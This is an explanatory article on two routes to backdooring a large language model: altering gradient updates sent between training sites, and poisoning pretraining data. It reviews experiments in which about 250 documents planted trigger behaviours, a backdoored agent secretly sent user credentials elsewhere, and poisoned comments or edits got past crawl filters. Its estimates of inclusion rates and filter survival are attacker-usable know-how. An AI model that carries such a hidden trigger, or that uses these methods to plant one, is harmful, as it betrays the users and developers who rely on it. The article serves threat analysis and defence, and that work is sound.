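# Tampering with training updates between sites versus poisoning pretraining data: two routes to a backdoored AI model

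## How a model in training can be given a hidden behaviour

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters by training the model on trillions of words of text. After each portion of text, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model predicts the text a little better. Anyone who can influence these adjustments can therefore affect how the finished model behaves.

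A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a model that appears only under conditions an attacker chose. The text or circumstance that activates it is the trigger. A foreign intelligence service might want a backdoor that makes a model leave exploitable flaws only in software it writes for banks or ministries. The service could plant documents on the web and wait for the developer to train on them. Or, if several data centres train the model together, it could alter the numbers they send each other.

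### A single training step

The training software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds them to the model. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software compares these probabilities with the token that really comes next and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model thought the true token unlikely. It then works backwards through the model to find, for each parameter, how much the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, written g. Last, the software moves all the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

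θ ← θ − η·g

Here θ stands for all the parameters together and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

Each step uses a large batch of text, and g is an average over the batch. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open family of models, describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on batches of 8 million tokens. Its main training phase covered 5.5 trillion tokens, or nearly 700,000 steps. One ordinary step changes the model very little, so a hidden behaviour has to come from many small changes or a few unusually large ones.

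### Sharing a run between data centres

The largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, and that much power is hard to find in one place. Companies have therefore begun to spread single runs over several data centres, or sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, name GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained this way. In the usual arrangement each of K sites holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. Site number k computes its own gradient g_k, the sites exchange their gradients, and every copy moves by the average:

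θ ← θ − η·(1/K)·Σ g_k

Each site sends an update, and combining these updates is called aggregation. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that the copies of the model do not drift apart because they all hold identical parameters at every step and apply the same change.

Exchanging gradients at every step requires very fast links. Kryś and colleagues give the example of a site that computes for 4 seconds and then spends 60 seconds synchronising over the public internet, so its processors are busy about 6% of the time. If it synchronises only once every 500 steps, the figure rises above 97%. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each site trains alone for H steps and then reports how far its parameters have moved. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) writes this as the old parameters minus the new ones,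 so the averaged difference can replace the gradient in the equation above. A second optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) then applies it with momentum, as *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) also describes. Momentum carries part of each change into later rounds. An update can therefore be the gradient from one step or the accumulated parameter change from hundreds of steps.

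This matters for security because it lets training traffic run over ordinary long-distance connections. Douillard (2026) announced the newest version of the method in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reporting that his team had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

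### Where the text comes from

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns mostly from public text. The developers of *Olmo 3* started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They cut these to 38.8 billion using simple rules on web address, length, symbols, repetition and language, then to 9.7 billion by removing copies, near-copies and repeated passages. Classifiers sorted the remaining text into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, and the developers chose how much of each to use, discarding weak text and repeating the best up to seven times. They then added academic papers, code and mathematics. The final mix was 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of it from the web. It included roughly one in eighty of the original web documents, though many of those left out were duplicates of documents that were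 included.

Most of these filters target poor text rather than hostile text. Some pipelines add checks that are closer to security. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens that was also filtered by blocking known malicious domains and running a classifier for prohibited content.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. Developers fine-tune the model on example conversations, train it to favour better answers over worse ones, and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards success. For the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that reasons before answering, post-training took about 9 days, compared with about 47 days for everything before it. Those 47 days include midtraining, a short intermediate stage on 100 billion tokens of selected text and worked problems. A backdoor introduced at the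 start of pretraining has to survive the rest of pretraining, midtraining and post-training.

### Where each attack enters the equation

An in-transit attacker can change data on the link between sites but controls no machine at either end. If this attacker adds δ to one site's update, the sum of the updates grows by δ, their average grows by δ/K, and under plain averaging the parameters move by an extra −ηδ/K.

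Suppose four sites are training a model with a single parameter and a learning rate of 0.1, and they report gradients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The average is 0.25, so the parameter falls by 0.025. If someone adds 0.8 to one report in transit, the average becomes 0.45 and the parameter falls by 0.045. The extra 0.02 is the learning rate times the added 0.8, divided by the number of sites (0.1 × 0.8 / 4).

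In a real model, δ has one entry for every parameter, and the attacker can set those entries to any numbers, whether or not any text would have produced them. This freedom is the main attraction of tampering, but there are practical difficulties. Averaging divides the alteration by K, so the attacker has to enlarge it to compensate, and a crude check on the size of updates may catch the enlarged version. The attacker also has to know which direction in parameter space produces the wanted behaviour, which presumably requires a copy of the current model or something close to it. If the altered update reaches only some copies of the model, the copies will no longer match, and a developer who compares them will see the difference. The attacker must also get past any encryption that protects the link.

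Training commonly uses gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update, and adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale each parameter's change according to its recent gradients. As a result, δ may shift the model by more or less than −ηδ/K, and its influence may last for many steps.

In the system that Douillard, Rush and colleagues built, a site's weight in the merged average depends on how much text it has processed since the last exchange, so 1/K applies only when all sites have equal weights.

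Poisoning acts one level down, within the computation of g_k. The poisoner writes a document and gets it into the training corpus. When training reaches that document, the software computes the gradient of the loss on it, as it would for any other, and averages it into the batch. That gradient depends only on the poisoner's words and the model's parameters at that moment. So a poisoner can move the parameters only in directions given by the gradient of some text, and only about as far as text of that length normally moves them.

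A single poisoned document pushes the model only slightly. In the pretraining experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and one of that length would make up about 0.02% of an Olmo-sized batch. Even so, 250 such documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A plausible reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so very little of the remaining corpus counteracts the poisoned documents.

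It is not obvious how much the restriction to text limits a poisoner. An attacker can search for training examples whose gradient points in roughly the same direction as an arbitrary δ. The attack taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists a method of this kind, called gradient alignment, but researchers had tested it on images, whose pixel values, unlike words, can change by small amounts.

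NIST makes the same distinction more generally, between control of training data and control of the model. Its example of model control is a participant who sends malicious updates in federated learning, where many parties train a model together without sharing their data. An attacker who tampers with updates in transit is in a weaker position than that participant, because they have no machine in the training run and no legitimate update of their own to send.

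Unlike an update tampered with between sites, a poisoned update arrives exactly as the site correctly computed it. Authenticated encryption, which hides data and lets the receiver detect any alteration, therefore offers no protection against it.

The two routes overlap in reinforcement learning, where a model may make a thousand forward passes for each change to its parameters. Kryś and colleagues point out that machines that only generate attempts need to send back just the text and its scores. Someone who tampered with that traffic would be poisoning data in transit.

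### What counts as a backdoor

The first backdoor attack of this kind, in 2017, targeted image classifiers. According to NIST, its inventors added a small patch to some training images and gave them a new label, and the classifier learned to give that label to any image with the patch. Souly and colleagues used a harmless example with language models, in which a model continues English text in English but switches to German when a particular trigger appears.

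Three scores measured the backdoor's performance. The attack success rate was the share of outputs after the trigger in which the model switched language. Clean accuracy was the share of outputs without the trigger in which it did not switch. Near-trigger accuracy was how often the model stayed in English after a string that merely resembled the trigger. An attacker wants a backdoor that scores high on all three. Ordinary tests can miss such a backdoor because the model behaves normally unless testers happen to use the trigger.

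*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) catalogues triggers that consist of a word, a whole sentence, a grammatical construction, a topic or a style of writing. It also divides an attack into injection, when the model learns the behaviour, and activation, when someone or something presents the trigger. A secret phrase is unlikely to turn up in testing, but somebody has to get it into the deployed model's input. A naturally occurring circumstance, such as code written in the style of a certain government contractor, can arise without the attacker's help, but the developer's own tests may also set it off.

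Degrading a model differs from giving it a backdoor. An attacker who only wants to make a rival's model worse can corrupt its training indiscriminately, and NIST observes that standard performance measures usually reveal this. A general bias also differs from a backdoor, since it shows up in everyday answers without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider systematic political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model because evaluators can find it fairly easily. That seems right for a slant across many subjects, but it is less safe to assume for a slant on one narrow question that nobody thinks to ask about. They consider secret loyalties the most worrying, where a model works for the attacker's interests across many situations and decides for itself how to do so. Backdoors and secret loyalties differ in degree. The word "trigger" fits less well as a wider range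 of circumstances sets off the behaviour and the model improvises more.

### Four questions for comparing the routes

Banerjee and Aarne rank data poisoning, in pretraining or post-training, as the primary way to attack a model's integrity. Four questions help to test whether that ranking holds for a state attacker, meaning an intelligence service or similar body with a large budget, knowledge of undisclosed software flaws, recruited insiders and the patience to work for years.

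An attacker can poison pretraining data without access to the developer's systems. Banerjee and Aarne cite a lone researcher who affected the model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by leaving text in public code repositories. Tampering with updates in transit requires a position on the path between two particular sites. The routes can also be combined. In one scenario Banerjee and Aarne describe, spies break into a company to study its data filters, then plant text in public that will pass them.

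For a state attempting either attack, money matters less than access and time. An undisclosed software flaw or a well-placed insider may be usable in only one operation. Olmo 3's web text stopped at the end of December 2024, nearly a year before the report on the model came out, so a poisoner would have had to publish the poisoned text before then and wait. Someone tampering with updates has to be in place and ready during the weeks of the training run.

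Stealth depends on whether anyone notices the attack during training, whether a later audit of the model, corpus or logs finds evidence of it, and whether the victim can then tell who was responsible. Poisoned documents may stay in a stored corpus for years, whereas an altered update is gone once the software has applied it, unless the developer kept records. Douillard, Rush and colleagues log their runs so that they can replay them exactly, a feature they built for resilience and debugging. Such a log might also let an investigator recompute a suspect update and compare the results.

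The last question is how reliably the intended behaviour reaches the deployed model. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Post-training may weaken it further or leave it unchanged. An attacker who can read the traffic between sites might be able to follow the model's progress and adjust the attack. A poisoner who controls only a web page may have to wait until the model is on sale to learn whether a crawler kept the text.

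## The 2025 experiments that planted a backdoor with 250 documents

Researchers used to ask what percentage of the training data an attacker would have to control. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training. The simplest, a trigger that makes the model produce gibberish, still worked when they poisoned only 0.001%.

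If a backdoor's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned, large models have some natural protection, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to poison more of it. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 15 billion tokens, or roughly 9 million documents of 1,680 tokens each. A state could easily generate that much text, but getting it all into a crawl unnoticed would be much harder.

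The 2024 experiments could not show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned documents mattered, because every model read the same 100 billion tokens and a smaller percentage always meant fewer poisoned documents. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), a study of models that match images with text, credits the idea that the number matters to a 2022 paper by Carlini and Terzis. *ToxicTextCLIP* also reports that attack success rises quickly once there are enough poisoned samples, then levels off.

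### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, separated the two by fixing the number of poisoned documents while the amount of clean text grew. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget. The smallest model therefore saw 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double their usual amount of text. They tested each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and ran every setting with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

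Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team scattered these documents at random through the training data to plant the same gibberish backdoor as in the 2024 study.

To measure gibberish, they used perplexity, which is high when the tokens in a text are improbable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N)·Σ log pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if each token were picked at random from 20 candidates. The team had each model continue 300 held-out passages, with and without the trigger, and took the difference in perplexity. At an increase of 50, the text was already visibly degraded.

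The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Anthropic's charts show the smallest increase, about 240, in the 600-million-parameter model, and increases of roughly 400 to 500 in the other three. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes largely overlap.

The timing of the backdoor's appearance is perhaps better evidence than the final scores. Perplexity after the trigger stayed flat for roughly the first half of training in the runs with 250 poisoned documents, and for roughly the first quarter in the runs with 500. In both cases, the backdoor began to appear once the models had trained on about 125 poisoned documents, which also explains why 100 were too few.

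The 250 documents average 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. In a hypothetical corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the same documents would make up about 3 parts in 100 million, about 36,000 times less than the old 0.1% budget. This last figure is an extrapolation, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough in a corpus of that size.

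The 2024 results resemble the 2025 ones after the same conversion to tokens. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack clearly worked with 1 million poisoned tokens (0.001% of the training data) but not with 100,000 (0.0001%). Souly and colleagues succeeded with 420,000 tokens and failed with 168,000. The match is rough because the two teams wrote different kinds of documents and measured success at different stages, but it fits a threshold in the amount of poison.

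### Why the number of documents matters more than their share

Gibberish is an unusual target because it amounts to the model breaking down, so the team tested a more specific change, switching from English to German. They used Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers had published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned documents switched to German after the trigger about equally often, regardless of how much clean text was mixed in.

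In a related test, they took checkpoints from about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through Pythia's training, and trained each one further on batches of entirely poisoned text. At the same learning rate, all three learned the backdoor within about four batches, although the last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first. Earlier training on clean text seems to offer little protection.

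The model needed more poisoned documents when they filled half of a batch than when they filled a tenth. Souly and colleagues hypothesize that the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned text. This makes sense mechanically, because each batch yields a single averaged gradient. A hundred poisoned documents in one batch affect only one update, while the same documents spread over a hundred batches have a smaller effect on each of a hundred updates, and each update builds on the last. In a run of 700,000 steps, 250 randomly placed documents would very probably all land in different batches, so someone poisoning web data would not need to control their spacing.

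The team briefly trained Pythia on poisoned text near the end of its training, then continued with clean text alone. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of clean training reduced it by a similar amount. In another test, the backdoor from one poison mixture faded faster at first than the backdoor from another, but had a higher success rate after 3,000 steps. Because the team had only three mixtures to compare, it drew no rule from this result.

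In fine-tuning, too, the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. One backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required. The researchers also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that made it switch languages, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three cases, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

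An appendix fits a formula to the GPT-3.5 runs, with n for the total number of examples and β for the number of poisoned ones:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

As the dataset size n grows, the number of poisoned examples β needed for a given success rate rises only with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. By this formula, increasing the data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number an attacker needs for 80% success from 32 to 37. Those figures are well below what the runs showed, and Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could produce a different equation, so the formula's shape is more informative than its values. For Pythia's pretraining, the best fit did not involve the size of the dataset.

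The near-constant number of poisoned examples needed also depends on keeping the training settings the same. In the GPT-3.5 runs, a sixteenfold difference in learning rate changed that number from 20 to 90, a much larger effect than that of a hundredfold difference in clean data. The order of the examples also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero.

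### Later tests of the count

Work published up to late 2026 mostly supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. It gives much less support to 250 as a number that applies generally.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a supporting result for an attack that makes a model reveal the examples used to fine-tune it. With 100 poisoned examples, the rate of near-verbatim extraction stayed between about 6% and 7.5% as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples, though a fourfold increase is not a demanding test.

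In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested the claim more stringently by varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently over 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. Their backdoor made a software agent secretly send the user's credentials elsewhere while it carried out its assigned task. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. The results showed a steady pattern when runs were grouped by the number of poisoned examples, but not when they were grouped by the poisoned share of the data. However, the threshold was much higher than in the earlier fine-tuning experiments. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

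Near that threshold, the outcome depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost identical training loss, yet the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A poisoner who gets only one attempt and cannot test the model would presumably want to be well above the threshold.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most important qualification for pretraining. It tested whether an agent would run an attacker's command after post-training, and counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. With a rare trigger and a 4-billion-parameter model, poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, about 500,000 documents, succeeded on 20% of prompts. About 50,000 documents succeeded on 0.8%, and 2,500 on 1.4%. Each result comes from a single run, which probably explains why the smallest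 dose did slightly better than the middle one. All the runs used a corpus of the same size, so they cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the corpus. Still, a harder backdoor can barely work even with ten times as many poisoned documents as in the gibberish experiment.

A finding by Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, complicates both ways of counting. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained a trigger. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for prompts without the trigger, the copy answered in German on 72% of triggered prompts and on none of the others. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect. (That a model can pick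 up German from lists of numbers at all is a separate oddity, known as subliminal learning, which depends on both models starting from the same parameters. The team found a similar strengthening in experiments that did not rely on it.)

Their explanation is that the trigger and the task always appear together in the poisoned examples, so the model can't learn from the data which of the two goes with the new behaviour. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, show that the behaviour goes with the trigger. In a related result, Pallakonda and colleagues found that when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent tended to misbehave without the trigger as well.

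So clean data can help make a backdoor conditional, and doesn't simply dilute the poison. A minimum number of poisoned examples was still necessary, and the effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format. Ordinary web text may or may not provide that kind of contrast for a given backdoor. If defenders train a small test model only on a batch of suspicious documents, the documents could look harmless even if they are poisoned.

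### Whether larger models are easier to poison

The larger models in the 2025 experiments trained on more clean text, which might weaken the poison, and had more parameters, which might help them learn from few examples. These two effects could cancel out, or both could be small. The runs with half and double the usual text suggest that the amount of clean text matters little, but they cover only a fourfold range of text and only the two smaller model sizes.

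Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of model size in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were poisoned. Larger models generally learned more of the unwanted behaviour. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for compliance with harmful requests and for a political slant. It was not significant for writing vulnerable code when the prompt gave a particular year (p = 0.13), which was the behaviour closest to what a state might want.

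In one family, Google's Gemma 2, larger versions instead appeared less susceptible. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for the code backdoor too, but dropping a family because its results differ from the rest is weak support for a conclusion. Bowen and colleagues also tested four of OpenAI's GPT models. Most did not learn the code backdoor, though GPT-4o mini learned it moderately at the highest dose.

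Other results mostly agree. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reports that 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many misclassifications in a 3-billion-parameter model as in one with 770 million. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines small sets of parameters added for fine-tuning and reports that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often as model size increased from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, but Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect of size in only one of their attacks.

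Anthropic's charts also hint that larger models are easier to backdoor. The backdoor took hold after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents in the 600-million-parameter model, but after about 100 to 125 in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. Overall, extra parameters probably help the attacker somewhat. But none of these studies tested a model close to frontier size, and Gemma 2 is a reason not to assume the trend always holds.

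### What the poison does to ordinary performance

A poisoner also needs the model to seem normal when the trigger is absent. In the 2025 gibberish runs, perplexity without the trigger stayed low and flat. A backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean version on all eight benchmarks the team ran.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how the damage to clean performance depends on the poison rate ε, the share of training tokens that someone has corrupted. They trained matched pairs of poisoned and clean models and compared perplexity on clean text. The relative increase Δ followed a power law:

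Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1 ≈ C·ε^a

In this equation, C and a are constants fitted to the runs. Simple theory predicts a = 2 because the loss curve is flat at its minimum, so a small parameter shift proportional to ε raises the loss only in proportion to ε². The measured exponent was not a whole number. It was near 1 early in training, then drifted down in smaller models and up in larger ones. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare patterns in the data that the model is still learning when training stops.

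If poisoning 1% of the tokens raised perplexity by 10% and the exponent a were 1, 250 poisoned documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus would raise perplexity by about 0.0016%, far too little to notice against the ordinary variation between runs. A larger exponent would make the increase even smaller.

That calculation takes the law well outside its tested range. Halder and colleagues used higher poison rates than the attack studies, did not measure backdoors, and caution that the law may not hold at very small rates. 250 documents are unlikely to visibly damage a large model, but the poisoned models' benchmark scores are better evidence for this than the power law. A developer watching overall quality would probably not notice the poisoning.

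### How far the result reaches

Producing gibberish and switching language are behaviours that are easy to learn and measure. To insert a subtle flaw into code for one kind of customer, a backdoored model must recognise the situation and write something suitable for it. Souly and colleagues leave open whether harder behaviours require more documents, and the later experiments with agents suggest that they do.

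The 2025 study did not put its models through realistic post-training either. Its closest test was a small exercise that trained the models to do the opposite of the backdoor by answering German questions in English. This reduced language switching in Pythia to almost zero. A developer who does not know what the backdoor does cannot target the training so precisely, so the exercise may overstate how easily ordinary post-training removes a backdoor.

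The experiments were also much smaller than a frontier training run. In the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, a poisoned document appeared about once per billion tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 60 billion tokens apart. Since backdoors fade under clean training, a model might lose part of what it learned from one document before it reached the next. The experiments showed no sign of this as the gap widened from 24 million tokens to a billion, but a gap nearly 60 times wider is untested. Developers also train for longer, relative to model size, than these experiments did. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, whereas none of the 72 models trained from scratch in the 2025 experiments exceeded 40.

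In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) does not apply success rates from one experiment to another when constructing attack scenarios. The same caution applies here. There is good evidence that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs does not grow in proportion to the corpus, at least for simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters. But that evidence does not give a number that a state could rely on for a complex backdoor in a much larger model.

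For a state, the main obstacle may be getting poisoned documents into the training data, not producing enough of them. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by access to data that developers will include, since anyone with one guaranteed page could simply make it longer. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that getting 250 documents into a final corpus could require planting text on 100,000 to 1 million web pages.

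## Getting poisoned text through crawling and filtering

The experiments with 250 documents put them straight into the training data. An outside attacker instead has to publish text on the web and hope that it stays up, that a crawler copies it and that no filter removes it. The inclusion probability of a planted text is the chance that it reaches the final corpus. The lower this probability is, the more pages the attacker has to publish.

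### Expired domains and timed edits

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) gave the first practical demonstration of how an outsider could do so. They studied ten image datasets whose maintainers distributed lists of web addresses with captions or names instead of the images themselves. Anyone training on one of these datasets had to download the images from the original sites, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names had expired, and whoever bought one could put a different picture at the old address. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each list hundreds of millions of images.

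The team bought a few of these domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted over 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. In a local simulation, replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M (0.00025% of the total) made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the method. The only domain that showed these signs belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

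Carlini and colleagues' second attack targeted Wikipedia. Developers usually train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied, even if an editor removes it minutes later. For most articles, they could predict the time of copying to within about half an hour. They conservatively estimated that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would get into a snapshot, with a median of 8.2% for the other languages they examined. At 6.5%, an attacker would need nearly 4,000 edits to get 250 into one snapshot, and account bans and editing limits would probably stop a campaign of that size.

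Six of the ten datasets now include cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that no longer match if an image changes, and the team added an option to the most popular download tool to check them. The check also rejects images that have only been resized, because resizing changes the hash. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared came without hashes. For Wikipedia snapshots, the team recommended copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back until moderators had reviewed the latest edits. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in the snapshots.

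Hashes can't protect a fresh crawl of the web, because no trusted earlier copy exists to compare it with. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3. Most of a language model's training text comes from ordinary web pages, which neither attack was designed to reach.

### Comments on other people's pages

Victoria Graf and colleagues took up that larger target in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. Their attacker owns no websites and posts comments on other people's. They split the inclusion probability into three factors, each conditional on the one before:

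P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

A page is injectable if an attacker can add text to it, for example by posting a comment. A scan of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl found comment sections on 3.4% of them.

The second factor is whether the comment remains after text extraction, in which software removes menus, sidebars and other clutter and reduces the page to plain text. To avoid posting anything on real sites, the team replaced existing comments in the archived pages with their own question-and-answer pairs of about 38 words. Text extraction kept 71.9% of them.

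The third factor is survival through the filters used for Dolma 3. The rule-based filters passed 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the checks for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier, which leaves about 5.5%. Removing duplicate documents made no further difference. Together:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

For 250 poisoned documents, the attacker would have to try about 250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

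This figure overstates the work involved, because it counts pages drawn at random from the crawl, and nearly all of those have no comments. On pages that do, about 4% of planted comments would survive extraction and filtering (0.719 × 0.055). The attacker therefore needs roughly 6,300 comments that stay in place, which is well within reach of an organisation that already runs fake accounts.

An attacker might have to search more pages or post more comments than the simulation estimated. Only about 23% of the pages with comments had a form that accepted posts without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would have to search more than 800,000 pages, though the number of comments needed would stay about the same. The simulation also left out moderators and spam filters, and the attacker would have to replace every comment they deleted before the crawler arrived.

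The length of the comments is perhaps a bigger problem. A 38-word comment is only about 50 tokens, far shorter than the poisoned documents in the 2025 experiments, and nobody has shown that 250 texts of that length would plant the same backdoor. The 190,000-page figure therefore combines an inclusion rate for short, fluent comments with a threshold measured on long, garbled documents. It is better read as an order-of-magnitude estimate of the pages needed to get text into a corpus than as the number needed to plant a backdoor.

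The filters removed poisoned pages mostly because of the content around the planted comments. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the poisoned versions. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

Advertising, another possible way to put text on other people's pages, failed completely, even though anyone can buy space through an automated exchange. The team examined over a million advertising slots on about 330,000 archived pages and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl does not run them. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but usually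 with a sealed frame whose contents the surrounding page cannot read. About 6% contained readable text, none of it written by an advertiser.

### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model paraphrase web text into cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested this on poisoned pages that had already passed every filter, using GPT-4o mini to rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The rewriting removed almost all of the crude poison. Gibberish after a trigger survived in 1.2% of documents, and a pattern that taught the model to repeat its instructions survived in 1.0%. But claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

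The result for jailbreaks, which are meant to make a model ignore its safety rules, is more informative about backdoors. The harmful content survived rewriting in 70% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. A backdoor depends on the two appearing together, so rewriting would break most backdoors that rely on an odd string of characters. It would probably be much less effective against a trigger based on meaning, such as a topic or a kind of customer, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. The team did not test such a trigger.

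### Poison already in the crawl

Activists who object to AI companies' use of their work already serve hostile text to crawlers on the live web. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the output of several of their tools. Poison Fountain generates fluent text and code with deliberate errors for websites to serve to crawlers. Other tools, called tarpits, trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. These tools use no trigger, so they are not backdoor attacks, but they show what happens to hostile text outside a simulation.

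Three of the eight web addresses that activists disclosed on Reddit left material in Common Crawl. The archive stored 564 distinct documents from those three between January and June 2026, only 14 of them from Poison Fountain. The other five left nothing, for ordinary reasons. For example, one blocked AI crawlers, and another built its pages with scripts that Common Crawl does not run. One tarpit page from early 2025 also got into FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset.

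The team then ran fresh output from the tools through reconstructions of four public filtering pipelines. The rules for the C4 dataset kept 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and DCLM-baseline's kept 0.1%. The filters removed the text because it looked like technical documentation, with many "words" that contain no letters. The rule responsible removed genuine documentation even more often.

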